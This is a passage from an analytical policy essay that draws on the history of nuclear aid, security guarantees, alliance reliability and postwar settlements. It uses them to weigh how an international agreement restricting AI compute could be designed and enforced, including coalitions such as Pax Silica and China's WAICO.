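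Nicholas Miller was more hopeful in *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation* (2017), which found that countries with nuclear energy programmes had not been significantly more likely to seek weapons. He argued that a civilian programme gives a country useful skills but also attracts inspectors and makes the country depend on foreign suppliers who can stop deliveries. In the mid-1970s, South Korea planned to buy a French plant for separating plutonium, but cancelled the purchase after the United States threatened to block finance for a power reactor and warned that their alliance would suffer.

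Such threats are much less effective once a country has learned to make the technology itself. In 2007 the IAEA suspended 22 of its 55 aid projects involving Iran after the UN Security Council demanded that Iran stop enriching uranium. Iran continued to enrich, using centrifuges based on designs that the Khan network had supplied without conditions.

The studies disagree partly because they measure different kinds of help. They agree that aid is riskiest when it gives a worried government lasting knowledge of the most sensitive steps, and safest when the recipient has to keep buying from a supplier that monitors it.

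### What this means for compute

Four features seem to explain much of the difference between these cases.

| Aid | Size of the need | Payment in stages | Other suppliers | Could the aid itself be misused? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marshall Plan | Large but temporary | Yes, by yearly vote | None on the same scale | Hardly |
| Multilateral Fund | Small, and should shrink | Yes, by project and audit | Few | Hardly, though factories can cheat |
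| Agreed Framework | Moderate | Yes, but years late | China, for oil | To some extent, through the reactors |
| Civilian nuclear help | Open-ended | Possible for fuel, not for knowledge | Several | Yes |
| AI compute | Large and growing | Possible for remote access, harder for chips | A few, including China | Yes |

Compute aid differs most from the Multilateral Fund's aid in how much recipients need. Engineers can price a refrigerator factory's new equipment, and the factory needs it only once. A state that limits AI loses growth it might otherwise have had, and nobody can audit that loss. If developers keep using more compute for each new generation of systems, donors will also face a larger request at every review, as their memory of the incident fades.

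Compute is much better suited to aid delivered in stages. Remote access to a data centre resembles the fuel oil supplied to North Korea, because donors can stop providing it. Chips are more like a reactor, which the recipient keeps once it is delivered, but better designs make them obsolete within a few years. A country that wanted to remain competitive would have to return to its suppliers for replacements, and donors could then ask for evidence of compliance.

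The strength of a threat to stop supplying AI chips depends on who else sells them. A member expelled from the agreement would struggle at first to replace the best chips, but Chinese companies also make AI chips and could gain each country that Washington cuts off as a customer. Unless China also refused to sell, the threat could prove as weak as the threat to stop North Korea's oil.

Compute, like civilian nuclear technology, can be misused. A hospital's computers could help train a forbidden system, whereas a factory that makes CFC-free refrigerators is no use for making CFCs. The danger is greatest in countries that feel threatened, as Fuhrmann found with nuclear aid. These countries may also be the most tempted to leave the agreement, so donors would have to supervise most closely the governments that trusted them least.

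## Have security promises been believed and kept?

Governments that feel threatened may want protection more than chips. Powerful states have offered protection in forms ranging from troops under a joint command to a few sentences in a UN resolution, and recipients have had good reason to care which they got.

### NATO and the fear of Germany

American planners wanted German coal and steel to help revive western Europe under the Marshall Plan. France wanted the coal too, but German armies had invaded it three times since 1870, and German steel could be used for tanks as well as bridges. Germany's good behaviour under foreign occupation proved little about what it would do once it had recovered and the troops had left.

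In the first half of 1948, the United States, Britain, France, Belgium, the Netherlands and Luxembourg met in London to plan a West German state. The Americans agreed that there would be no general withdrawal of occupation forces until peace in Europe was secure. Even so, the French parliament accepted the plan only narrowly. In April 1949, the United States, Canada and ten European countries signed the North Atlantic Treaty in Washington. Four days later, also in Washington, the American, British and French foreign ministers agreed on how to combine their occupation zones under a West German government.

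The timing suggests that France accepted German recovery partly because the United States had promised by treaty to defend France. But the recovery had begun before the treaty, and Marshall aid had already been arriving for a year. The Ruhr, Germany's industrial centre, lay in the British zone, so London and Washington could have rebuilt it over French objections. France also needed American money, which it risked losing if it objected.

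The guarantee probably mattered more for what followed. In May 1950 France proposed to put French and German coal and steel under a common authority, and in 1955 it let West Germany join NATO. France is unlikely to have taken those steps in return for aid alone.

### How the American promise became believable

The North Atlantic Treaty requires less of its members than is often assumed. Article 5 treats an attack on one member as an attack on all, but each member then takes "such action as it deems necessary". A government could comply by sending only medical supplies. American senators wanted this discretion because only Congress can declare war.

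Later decisions strengthened the promise. After North Korea invaded South Korea in June 1950, President Truman sent four more divisions to Europe and appointed Dwight Eisenhower as NATO's first supreme commander. A Soviet attack would now have killed American soldiers in its first hours, which would have made it very difficult for a president to stay out of the war. About 60,000 US Army soldiers were still in Europe at the end of the century, according to *Measuring alliance reliability* (Storm, 2023), a study for the Norwegian Defence Research Establishment.

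The joint command also reassured Germany's neighbours about German rearmament. When West Germany joined, it placed its combat forces under NATO's commander and gave up the right to make nuclear, biological or chemical weapons on its territory. Britain promised to keep four divisions on the continent. France could therefore watch the rearmament from inside the same organisation. Rice University's *Allies’ military strength, foreign-policy positions important for deterring potential challengers* (2015) reports research by the political scientist Brett Ashley Leeds suggesting that alliances also deter outside threats better when they provide for military coordination in peacetime.

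Some allies still had doubts. President de Gaulle asked whether the United States would risk New York to save Paris. France tested its own nuclear bomb in 1960 and left NATO's joint command in 1966, although it remained a party to the treaty.

Denis Healey, Britain's defence minister in the 1960s, said that a 5 per cent chance of American retaliation was enough to deter the Russians, but that the Europeans needed 95 per cent to feel reassured. Invented numbers show how both can be true. Suppose an attacker would gain 10 if the ally stayed out and lose 190 if it fought. A 5 per cent chance of intervention is then enough to remove any expected gain from attacking. Suppose also that a threatened state expects an attack, would lose 200 if its ally abandoned it, and could protect itself by spending 10 on its own weapons. It will rely on its ally only if it is at least 95 per cent sure of help.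 A guarantee can therefore prevent a war and still fail to keep its recipient from arming. An AI agreement would need the higher level of confidence, because its members have to be willing to keep holding back.

### NATO's credibility in 2026

Many allies are now much less confident of American help. The Strategist's *Australia and Japan are stewards of a wavering order* says that concerns about American reliability are old but have grown much stronger under President Trump, who has talked of annexing Greenland, part of the Kingdom of Denmark, a NATO ally. In May 2025, CNAS's *The U.S. Military Needs to Relearn Nuclear Signaling* judged that American nuclear protection was becoming less credible and that Japan, South Korea and Ukraine had begun to treat having their own nuclear weapons as a legitimate policy option. In March 2026, Dalton described officials, politicians and analysts in Washington,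 Seoul, Tokyo and Warsaw who see merit in letting friendly countries acquire nuclear weapons.

European governments are also making promises to one another. In July 2025 Britain and France, Europe's two nuclear powers apart from Russia, declared that both would respond to any extreme threat to Europe. Engelsberg Ideas' *How America's allies can preserve the West* counts three major security pacts between Britain and European allies in less than a year.

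Yet no member has left NATO. At The Hague in June 2025, its members set a target of spending 5 per cent of output on defence and related needs by 2035, partly to keep the United States committed. The Strategist also finds that America's core allies are not responding with the hedging many people predicted. A 2023 law bars presidents from leaving NATO without the consent of two-thirds of the Senate or an act of Congress. The law makes a change of president less dangerous to the treaty, but it cannot force a reluctant president to fight. By Healey's standard, the guarantee may still be strong enough to deter an attack, but it no longer reassures everyone it protects.

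### The Budapest Memorandum

When the Soviet Union broke up in 1991, about 1,900 strategic nuclear warheads remained in Ukraine, along with 176 intercontinental missiles and about 40 heavy bombers. Russia, Britain and the United States signed a memorandum with Ukraine in Budapest on 5 December 1994, when Ukraine joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty as a state without nuclear weapons. Ukraine had sent its last warheads to Russia by June 1996.

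The three powers promised to respect Ukraine's independence and existing borders. They also promised not to put economic pressure on it to gain advantages, and not to use force against it except in self-defence or otherwise in accordance with the UN Charter. With a narrow exception, they would not use nuclear weapons against it. If Ukraine was attacked or threatened with nuclear weapons, they would ask the Security Council to act. They would also consult if questions arose about these commitments.

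The Budapest Memorandum did not commit any country to defend Ukraine, and it set no penalty for violations. American negotiators insisted on the English word "assurances" because "guarantees" suggested a commitment like the one NATO allies have. The Ukrainian and Russian versions use a word that means guarantees, which helped Ukrainian leaders present the deal at home as stronger than it was.

Ukraine received the economic part of the bargain. Russia supplied fuel for its power stations to compensate for the uranium in the warheads, and the United States helped pay for dismantling the missiles. The fuel and money arrived within a few years, while Ukraine was still handing over weapons. The promise to respect its borders, however, had to last indefinitely, and after 1996 Ukraine had no warheads left to withhold.

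Russian troops seized Crimea in February and March 2014, and Russia then annexed it. When Ukraine asked for consultations, the American and British foreign ministers met its representative in Paris, but the Russian foreign minister did not attend. President Putin argued that Ukraine's revolution had created a new state, with which Russia had signed nothing. Russia also supported an armed revolt in eastern Ukraine, and in February 2022 it invaded the whole country. It vetoed Security Council resolutions against its actions in 2014 and 2022.

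Russia plainly broke the promise it made to Ukraine in the Budapest Memorandum. Britain and the United States arguably kept theirs, because they had promised so little. They imposed sanctions on Russia and sent Ukraine large quantities of weapons after the 2022 invasion, but the memorandum required neither.

### Could Ukraine have used the weapons?

People who think Ukraine lost little by giving up its nuclear weapons point out that Moscow controlled the launch codes. The missiles were designed to reach the United States, so many were poorly suited to striking nearby Russian targets. The warheads also needed regular maintenance from factories in Russia. Ukraine's economy was collapsing, and the country would have risked sanctions and isolation by keeping the weapons.

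Others reply that Ukraine had physical custody of the warheads and was home to some of the Soviet Union's best missile engineers. A factory in Dnipropetrovsk had built intercontinental missiles, and a firm in Kharkiv had designed guidance systems. With time, Ukraine could perhaps have replaced the controls or reused the nuclear material. The political scientist John Mearsheimer argued in 1993 that Ukraine should keep a nuclear force because no other deterrent would work against Russia.

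The objections are strong for 1994 but weaker for 2014, because Ukraine would have had twenty years by then to solve the technical problems. Russia might not have allowed it that much time, though, because of the power shift problem: a country trying to gain control of nuclear weapons is a tempting target until it succeeds. Even without a usable deterrent, the weapons gave Ukraine bargaining power, because Washington and Moscow both wanted them removed.

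### New guarantees for Ukraine

During 2025, Ukraine sought a promise much closer to NATO's, asking for guarantees modelled on Article 5 to support any peace with Russia. In September, 26 countries in a group led by Britain and France said they would contribute to a force for Ukraine after a ceasefire. In Paris on 6 January 2026, Britain and France signed a declaration of intent to station troops in Ukraine. The wider group endorsed the United States leading the monitoring of a ceasefire and proposed binding commitments to help Ukraine if Russia attacked again.

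Later that month, President Zelensky said a separate American guarantee was ready to sign and would go to Congress for approval. He had asked for a commitment lasting decades, while Washington had offered 15 years. All of this depended on a ceasefire, and Russia said it would treat foreign troops in Ukraine as legitimate targets.

These plans would fix several faults in the Budapest Memorandum, since soldiers would be in place and a legislature would have voted for the promise. But the countries making the promise had not sent troops to fight Russia in almost four years of full-scale war, so Ukraine could reasonably doubt that they would in the next one. Supporters can answer that it is easier to keep soldiers in a country at peace than to send them into a war, and that Russia might be reluctant to attack them. The same approach worked for NATO, but NATO put its troops in position before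 any attack.

### Assurances for members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty

Most countries that gave up the nuclear option received weaker promises than Ukraine did. In June 1968, shortly before the Non-Proliferation Treaty opened for signature, the Security Council adopted Resolution 255 by ten votes to none, with five abstentions. The resolution welcomes help for non-nuclear states that face a nuclear threat, but that help would come through the Council, where each permanent member has a veto. A state threatened by a permanent member could therefore expect no help.

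China tested a nuclear bomb in 1964, two years after defeating India in a border war. In 1967 an Indian envoy, L. K. Jha, went to Moscow and Washington to ask both superpowers for protection. He did not obtain a commitment that satisfied his government, and India abstained on UN Security Council Resolution 255 and stayed out of the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

Resolution 984 of April 1995 went somewhat further. In it, the Council took note of recent statements by all five recognised nuclear powers promising not to use nuclear weapons against non-nuclear members of the treaty. China's promise was unconditional, while the other four made an exception for a state that attacked them or their allies together with a nuclear power. The resolution also mentioned medical, technical and humanitarian help for victims of a nuclear attack.

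A month later, the treaty's members agreed to extend it indefinitely. Until then, non-nuclear states could have threatened to let it lapse or to renew it for only a limited period. Those states have asked for legally binding assurances for all members ever since and have not received them. An AI agreement with a fixed term, such as the five years Finke proposes, would give weaker members a regular chance to demand that stronger ones keep their promises.

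No state has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945, so the nuclear powers have kept their central promise. Keeping it has required little sacrifice, because they had many other reasons to refrain. The assurances also cover only nuclear weapons. The promises in Resolution 984 therefore did not apply when the United States and Israel attacked Iran's nuclear sites with conventional weapons in June 2025, even though Iran was a member of the Non-Proliferation Treaty. A promise not to use AI against another member's power grid would have the same weakness if the state making it remained free to bomb the grid.

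### Libya

In December 2003 Muammar Gaddafi, Libya's ruler, announced that he would give up his nuclear and chemical weapons programmes and his long-range missiles. He had negotiated secretly with Britain and the United States for nine months. Libya had bought centrifuges and weapon designs from the Khan network but was still far from having a bomb. Inspectors removed the most sensitive equipment within weeks. The United States lifted most of its sanctions in 2004 and restored full diplomatic relations in 2006.

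Gaddafi received no published guarantee that his government would survive, but accounts of the talks suggest that American and British officials indicated they would not try to overthrow him if he changed his behaviour. In February 2011 Libyans rebelled against him, and his forces advanced on Benghazi. The Security Council authorised the use of force to protect civilians on 17 March, with Russia and China abstaining. NATO aircraft then helped the rebels win the war, and rebels killed Gaddafi that October.

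Western governments can say that they intervened in Libya in 2011 in response to a threatened massacre, and that the 2003 weapons deal had not given Libya's government permission to carry one out. France, which pressed hard for intervention, had also not taken part in that deal. Neither point would reassure another ruler thinking of disarming. Britain and the United States had new leaders by 2011, and Libya's understanding with those two governments had not restrained France.

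In March 2011 North Korea's foreign ministry called the Libyan bargain a way of disarming a country before invading it. When an American official recommended the "Libya model" for North Korea in 2018, North Korea threatened to cancel a summit. But it had tested nuclear weapons before Gaddafi fell, so Libya gave it a new argument for a decision it had already made. It is also uncertain whether Libya could have built a bomb by 2011, or whether a bomb would have saved Gaddafi from a revolt at home.

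### Do guarantees prevent arming and attack?

Famous cases may be misleading, so political scientists have compared large numbers of countries. In *Security Guarantees and Allied Nuclear Proliferation*, Bleek and Lorber (2013) combined a statistical comparison with a study of South Korea from the late 1960s to the mid-1980s, and concluded that guarantees significantly reduce their recipients' tendency to seek nuclear weapons. Gartzke and Kroenig, introducing a collection of such research, explain that studies in this field distinguish between exploring the nuclear option, pursuing a weapon, acquiring one and possessing it. This matters because a guarantee might stop a government from building a bomb without stopping it from studying how.

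South Korea's behaviour fits the finding. The United States withdrew about 20,000 soldiers in 1971, and President Park Chung-hee started a secret nuclear weapons programme soon afterwards. An American threat to withdraw protection later helped make him cancel the French plutonium plant. The guarantee therefore worked partly by reassuring South Korea and partly by giving the United States leverage. An AI agreement could use protection in both ways, but a member that came to fear abandonment might begin a secret project, as Park did.

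*Signaling Alliance Commitments* (Fuhrmann and Sechser, 2014) tested whether stationing nuclear weapons in an ally's territory helps protect it from attack. The study covered 1950 to 2000 and identified 23 foreign nuclear deployments. The difference in attacks between host countries and others was statistically negligible. Having a nuclear-armed ally, however, was one of the best ways to deter attack and worked far better than an ordinary alliance. Fuhrmann and Sechser's summary of the research, *To help allies, send security guarantees, not nuclear bombs* (2014), concluded that promises of protection deterred attacks as well as deployments did.

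Fuhrmann and Sechser's result fits Patell and Guest's reasoning that what a state has already spent is weak evidence of what it will do later, whereas a public promise can create a penalty for breaking it. But governments may send nuclear weapons to the allies in most danger, which could hide the weapons' effect. Suppose a typical ally has a 2 per cent chance of being attacked each year, while an ally on a dangerous border has a 4 per cent chance without foreign nuclear weapons and a 2 per cent chance with them. Once the weapons were in place, both allies would be attacked at the same rate, and the weapons would appear to do nothing even though they had halved the risk. Fuhrmann and Sechser also tested the effect of nuclear weapons, not troops, so their finding does not show that the soldiers in Europe were unnecessary.

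### How often do allies keep their word?

Studies in the 1980s found that states joined their allies in war only about a quarter of the time. Leeds, Long and Mitchell (2000), in *Reevaluating Alliance Reliability*, thought this measure unfair, because many treaties cover only certain enemies or regions and some do not require anyone to fight. When they checked what each treaty promised, they found that states honoured their alliances 74.5 per cent of the time in wars between 1816 and 1944.

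Berkemeier and Fuhrmann (2018), in *Reassessing the Fulfillment of Alliance Commitments in War*, used the same approach but extended the period to 2003, and the share of commitments honoured fell to 50 per cent. Storm's review of their data indicates that most of the drop comes from cases after 1944. They count only six of these 43 cases as honoured, or 14 per cent. Since half of all 102 cases were honoured, about 45 of the 59 cases up to 1944 must have been, or 76 per cent. The two studies therefore found similar rates for the years they share.

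Selection bias is part of the reason alliances look much less reliable after 1945. Both studies can count an alliance only if a war tests it, so an alliance that deters every attacker never enters the data, however reliable it is. Storm calculates that 53 per cent of the defence alliances active before 1945 faced such a test, compared with 19 per cent afterwards. NATO does not appear in the later sample.

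The recorded rate at which allies keep their promises can fall even when no promise has become less reliable. Suppose there are 100 alliances. Half are strong and would keep their promises 90 per cent of the time, and half are weak and would do so 20 per cent of the time, for an average of 55 per cent. If rivals attack members of ten strong alliances and 40 weak ones, allies will help in nine of the strong cases and eight of the weak ones, and a researcher will record a rate of 17 in 50, or 34 per cent. If nuclear weapons then deter every attack on the strong alliances, only the 40 weak cases remain and the recorded rate drops to 20 per cent.

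This bias lowers the figures in both studies, but it should lower the later ones more. Another bias raises them. A government that does not want to fight for an ally can sometimes end the alliance before war comes, so it is not counted as breaking its promise. Governments also avoid signing promises they expect to break. The 74.5 per cent figure therefore describes states that chose their promises with some care, and it would be rash to expect the same rate from governments that signed an AI agreement in alarm.

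Whether a promise counts as kept also depends on what counts as help. Berkemeier and Fuhrmann require an ally to fight, which they define as losing at least 100 soldiers or contributing at least 1,000 troops. In August 1958 China began shelling islands held by Taiwan and fired about 475,000 rounds in six weeks. The United States supplied Taiwan with artillery and air-to-air missiles, escorted its supply boats and planned nuclear strikes. China then declared a ceasefire, and Taiwan kept the islands. Berkemeier and Fuhrmann count this as a broken promise because American forces did not join the fighting. When El Salvador and Honduras went to war in 1969, the United States had defence commitments to both, so it could not have fought for one without fighting against the other.

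Other failures in the data are real. In 1956 the Soviet Union invaded Hungary, which it had promised to defend. The Arab League, whose members had promised to defend one another, accounts for seven of the broken commitments. *What Does it Mean to be a Reliable Ally?* (Chiba, Johnson and Leeds 2025) also finds that a small number of closely related cases explains the poor record of multilateral alliances since 1945. Using updated data, the paper estimates that states fulfilled about two-thirds of the alliances invoked by wars over two centuries.

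### What separates kept promises from broken ones

*Alliance Reliability in Times of War* (Leeds 2003) examines why states broke alliance promises between 1816 and 1944. Changes in a state's power or in how it makes policy were strong predictors, which supports the concern about power shifts and type shifts. Great powers and undemocratic states were also more likely to break promises, apparently because they faced milder consequences. IGCC's *Why Democracies Aren't More Reliable Alliance Partners* disputes the importance of democracy and gives more weight to a state's strategic position and its opportunities to escape its commitments. On either account, relying on promises from the United States or China would be risky, because both are great powers and AI could change their strength quickly.

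The cases suggest two further differences. First, NATO's members feared the Soviet Union more than they feared the United States, whereas Ukraine and Hungary had promises from the state that later attacked them. Second, West European countries kept their own armies while relying on American help, whereas Ukraine and Libya gave up their bargaining power within a few years in return for restraint that had to last for decades.

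A narrow written promise also seems to last better than a broad understanding. In February 1990, US Secretary of State James Baker told Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev that NATO would not move "one inch" east if a united Germany belonged to it. Nobody put this in a treaty, and Russia and the West still argue about what it covered. The treaty on German unification signed that September barred foreign troops and nuclear weapons from the former East Germany. Western governments have broadly kept to it, although Russia complained in 2024 about foreign officers at a naval headquarters in Rostock.

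### Who could make such promises about AI?

The United States could offer its allies something like NATO's early signals by permanently placing specialists in their power companies and banks and running a joint centre to watch for attacks on their networks. Allies would see every day whether the help was real, and an attack would involve Americans from the start. But doubts about American reliability would carry over to the new promise, and few governments outside the alliance would want American specialists inside their networks.

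Such protection might also drive China away. *Alliances Commitment Problems War* (2021) argues that concessions in the negotiations of 1990, including substantial loans, persuaded the Soviet Union to accept a united Germany in NATO. A protector could likewise compensate a rival alarmed by its new alliance. But the paper's model also predicts that compensation will fail, and war may follow, if the shift in power is too large and too fast, as a shift caused by AI could be.

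A joint promise by Washington and Beijing would suit a broad agreement better, since a member could accept it without choosing a side. But it would resemble the protection India sought in 1967 and might fail for a similar reason. Each power would hesitate to commit itself against its own friends, and neither could defend a member against the other without risking a war between them.

Middle-sized states could instead promise to help one another. *International reputation and alliance portfolios* finds that states tend to bring unreliable allies into multilateral alliances, which dilute the risk, and that states with such partners form more alliances as a precaution. This approach suits emergency help because a victim does not need every member to respond. If ten members each had a 60 per cent chance of sending engineers after an attack, and decided independently, at least three would do so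 in almost 99 per cent of cases. A great power could lower that figure by threatening all ten at once, because their decisions would no longer be independent.

No outside power is strong enough to protect the United States and China from each other. Each would have to rely on its own ability to respond if the other broke its word. The experience of Ukraine and Libya suggests they should not destroy this ability at the start. They could store surplus chips under seal on their own territory, with inspectors watching, and dismantle them in matched stages. Each state would be less afraid to join if it could recover its chips on discovering that the other had cheated. But a state could also recover its chips in order to cheat, so this arrangement would be easier to leave than the one in MIRI's draft, which requires a departing member to give up its large clusters.

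## Is an inclusive order more durable than a smaller coalition?

The United States and China could dismantle chips in matched stages only if both belonged to the same agreement. A smaller coalition of the United States and its allies would be easier to negotiate, but China could train the systems that members had given up and sell chips to any state that disliked the coalition's rules.

Supporters of an inclusive order want as few states as possible to hold out. They also expect governments to be more willing to obey rules they helped write. Supporters of a smaller coalition reply that like-minded states can accept stricter limits, decide faster and trust one another with the intelligence needed to catch cheats.

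Western export controls illustrate both arguments. From 1949 the United States and its allies coordinated their sales to the Soviet bloc through a committee called CoCom, which eventually had 17 members. Any member could veto another's sale of a listed product. Companies still evaded the rules, and in the early 1980s a Japanese and a Norwegian firm sold the Soviet Union equipment for making quieter submarine propellers. The members dissolved CoCom in 1994, after their common enemy had disappeared.

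Its successor, the Wassenaar Arrangement of 1996, included Russia and now has more than 40 members, but each decides for itself what to export. The arrangement has survived partly because its members have to do so little. Since invading Ukraine in 2022, Russia has used the consensus rule to obstruct additions to its list of controlled goods, so the United States and its allies have introduced some new controls on chips and quantum computers outside the arrangement.

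### Three settlements after major wars

In *After Victory* (2001), the political scientist John Ikenberry asks how the winner of a great war can turn a temporary advantage into a lasting order. The winner could dominate weaker states, abandon them, or join institutions that limit how it uses its power. Ikenberry calls the last option strategic restraint. It gives weaker states less to fear and more reason to consent to the order. The winner then has less need to coerce them, and the rules may continue to serve its interests after its power has declined.

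Suppose the leading state can use coercion to take 80 of every 100 units of shared gains while it is dominant, and 40 after others catch up, but coercion uses up 25 units in each period. It keeps 55 units in the first period and 15 in the second, for a total of 70. Rules that gave it 50 in each period would leave it with 100, so it would do better to accept restraint. If it expected to stay dominant, however, it would keep 55 in both periods, for a total of 110, and would prefer coercion. Ikenberry's bargain therefore appeals to a leader that expects to decline. A government that thought AI would give it a permanent lead would have much less reason to accept it.

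After defeating France in 1815, Britain, Russia, Austria and Prussia made it pay 700 million francs and occupied part of the country. Only three years later, they withdrew their troops and admitted France to the great powers' meetings, but they also secretly renewed their alliance in case France attacked again. The great powers then avoided war with one another until 1854, although Britain soon refused to support the others' interventions against revolutions.

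In 1919 the victors did not let Germany negotiate the peace treaty, and neither Germany nor Soviet Russia was a founding member of the League of Nations. The US Senate rejected the treaty, so the United States stayed out of the League. As a result, France also lost a separate security guarantee. Britain and the United States had promised to defend it against Germany, but the Senate never voted on the American promise, and the British promise depended on the American one.

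Exclusion was probably not the only reason this settlement failed. Germany joined the League in 1926 and left in 1933, after the Depression and Hitler's rise to power. The Soviet Union joined in 1934, and the League expelled it in 1939 for attacking Finland. Admitting resentful states late did not make them loyal, and a change of government could undo any goodwill membership had created.

After 1945 there were in effect two settlements. The Soviet Union received a permanent seat and a veto in the UN Security Council, but it did not join the International Monetary Fund or the World Bank. The United States built a much closer order among the Western states, which soon included defeated West Germany and Japan, through NATO and economic institutions. Allies could lobby Washington and argue with it in regular meetings. Ikenberry thinks democracies are better at restraining their own power in this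 way because other governments can observe and influence their decisions. If he is right, China would find it harder than the United States to reassure smaller members of an AI agreement, though a democracy that changes course at every election would also have difficulty reassuring them.

Realists, who explain international politics mainly by power and fear, doubt that the institutions mattered so much. John Mearsheimer argued in *The False Promise of International Institutions* (1994) that institutions largely reflect the distribution of power and have little effect of their own. On this view, western Europe cooperated after 1945 because it feared the Soviet Union and needed American protection. The rules also restrained Washington less than Ikenberry suggests. President Nixon ended the dollar's link to gold in 1971 without consulting America's allies, and the United States invaded Iraq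 in 2003 without the Security Council's authorisation.

Ikenberry can point out that when the Soviet Union collapsed, NATO's members stayed and former Soviet allies asked to join. Realists answer that the United States was then stronger than ever, so an alliance with it was still attractive. CoCom supports the realists, because its members gave up their strict controls within three years of the collapse. NATO fits Ikenberry's theory better, but it also required less sacrifice from most members once the Soviet threat had gone.

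Three settlements are too few to show which of these explanations is right. But if realists are even partly right, an AI agreement has a disadvantage that NATO did not. NATO's members were reminded of the danger every day by a rival army across the border. Fear of another AI incident could unite governments for a while, but a successful agreement would prevent the incidents that remind them of the danger.

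### Starting small

George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom argue in *Managing the Evolution of Multilateralism* (1998) that deep cooperation among many states should begin with those that want it most. If everyone joins at the beginning, reluctant states help set the common rules and weaken them. A smaller group can set demanding rules and admit other states later, as they come to want similar rules. The European Union developed in roughly this way, from six countries that pooled their coal and steel industries in 1951 to 27 members today.

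Suppose five states of equal size would agree to shrink their largest AI training runs by at most 60, 50, 50, 20 and 10 per cent. If all five must accept the same cut, they can agree only on 10 per cent, for a total of 50 percentage points. The three most willing states could agree on 50 per cent each, for a total of 150. If one of the others later joined on the same terms, the total would rise to 200.

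Michael Gilligan replied in *Is There a Broader-Deeper Trade-off in International Multilateral Agreements?* (2004) that the trade-off between wide membership and strict commitments comes from assuming that all members must do the same thing. If states can take on different duties, a reluctant member need not weaken anyone else's. In the example, all five states could commit to their own maximum, for a total of 190 points at once. The Montreal Protocol combined wide membership with strict limits partly by giving developing countries later deadlines.

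Adding up members' cuts makes sense for greenhouse gases, because a tonne does the same damage wherever it comes from, but it is a poor measure for AI, where one dangerous system might be enough to cause another incident. The member that cut its largest training runs by only 10 per cent could undo the restraint of the other four. Gilligan's solution would therefore work best if the lightest duties went to states that could not train frontier systems anyway.

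Starting with a small coalition also fails if the most willing states are not the ones that matter. In 2017, 122 countries voted for a treaty banning nuclear weapons. It took effect in 2021, but none of the nine nuclear-armed states has joined. A strict AI agreement among countries with few chips would have the same problem.

### Making outsiders pay

In *Climate Clubs* (2015), the economist William Nordhaus proposed a way for a coalition to grow. Members would adopt a common price for carbon emissions and put a uniform tariff on all imports from non-members. He tested the idea in a 15-region model. Without penalties, regions did almost nothing beyond what they would have done alone. With a carbon price of $25 a tonne, tariffs of a few per cent brought in nearly every region. At $100 a tonne, even a 10 per cent tariff did not bring in all of them.

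A small coalition needs harsher penalties than a large one, unless it controls something that outsiders cannot buy elsewhere, which might be true of advanced chips. Limits on AI cost the member with a $400bn economy $3.2bn a year. If the coalition buys $64bn of that country's exports, a 5 per cent tariff cancels the gain from staying out, assuming the country's companies bear the whole cost of the tariff. If the coalition buys only $16bn, the tariff has to be 20 per cent.

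Like compensation, the penalties would have to grow with the AI economy. A powerful outsider could also retaliate. In October 2025 China announced tighter controls on exports of rare earths, metals that the electronics industry needs. It suspended the controls weeks later in a deal that included US concessions. A club whose members depend on an outsider's materials may have to relax its penalties before the outsider gives in.

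### Pax Silica

Pax Silica, the largest American-led coalition on AI, deals with supplies, and its members have accepted no limits on AI. ITIF's *Tracking Pax Silica's Evolution* (2026) describes its aim as securing the minerals, energy, chips and factories that AI depends on. The United States, Britain, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Australia and Israel signed its founding declaration in December 2025, and by August 2026 it had 25 signatories. The European Commission signed for the European Union, and its 25 June announcement, *Commission signs Pax Silica declaration* (2026), listed secure chip supplies and new opportunities for European business among the reasons.

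Thirty-five countries have signed another 2026 text, the AI Opportunity Statement. It commits them to policies that favour growth over strict regulation of AI, according to MLex's *US publishes list of nations signing Pax Silica AI declaration* (2026). The United States has therefore used its wider coalition to discourage the kind of rules that an agreement after a serious incident would need.

On 15 November, ten members went further in the San Francisco Declaration, which Tulsa Today's *Secure Foundations* (2026) reprints. All seven founders signed, along with India, Qatar and the United Arab Emirates. They agreed that they should together protect both technology whose theft or transfer would give hostile actors a military advantage or undue economic power, and infrastructure such as ports, energy supplies and data networks. They also resolved to set up working groups, with five proposed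 topics including supply-chain cooperation and security.

The Tribune's *US, India and 8 other nations sign San Francisco Declaration* quotes the US State Department as saying the coalition now has "a common baseline and a path to act on it". But the declaration contains no penalties, inspections or promise to defend a member. As in Downs, Rocke and Barsoom's approach, a smaller group is trying to deepen cooperation, but it has not yet said what its members must do.

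The coalition could still become the core of a club. The Carnegie Endowment notes that some observers already call Pax Silica a club because its members might be able to enforce chokepoints in the chip supply chain. Members are also starting to receive benefits of their own. The National's *At the US Institute of Peace, the US announced new initiatives* (2026) reports a planned "Pax Pass" for partners that ship valuable AI products through Panama.

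China's government-run press portrays the coalition as a hostile bloc. Science and Technology Daily's *San Francisco Declaration Can't Stop the Trend of AI Cooperation* (2026) accuses the ten signatories of building "an exclusive small circle" and blockading the AI supply chain. The United States made that charge easier to believe by further restricting Chinese access to advanced chips the day after the signing.

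### The United Nations and China's alternative

The UN's arrangements for AI include nearly every country but impose almost no obligations. In August 2025 the General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The panel's 40 experts serve in a personal capacity and summarise the evidence on AI's opportunities and risks without recommending particular policies. The Dialogue lets governments and others discuss AI governance, with meetings planned for Geneva in July 2026 and New York in 2027. Both deal only with non-military AI.

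The United States, the leading AI power, opposed even this. The Assembly approved the panel's members in February 2026 by 117 votes to two, with only Paraguay joining the United States in voting against. The panel therefore has broad support but lacks the consent of the state whose consent matters most. It could still be useful after a serious incident if its experts could establish what had happened and governments on both sides believed them.

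China presents itself as the defender of wide participation. *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance*, published by the China-based World Internet Conference, supports a UN-centred system and lists China's proposals. In its 2023 Global AI Governance Initiative, China called for all countries to have equal rights to develop and use AI, and opposed exclusive groups that hold other countries back. It followed this in 2025 with an action plan and a proposal for a new international body.

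Twenty-nine countries founded that body, the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO), by signing an agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026. The Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026) describes it as an independent intergovernmental organisation that follows the purposes of the UN Charter. Besides China, its founders include Russia, Indonesia, Pakistan, Kazakhstan and Laos, according to Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026). Eight more countries joined soon afterwards, and most members are in Asia, Africa and Latin America (SESEC's *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation*).

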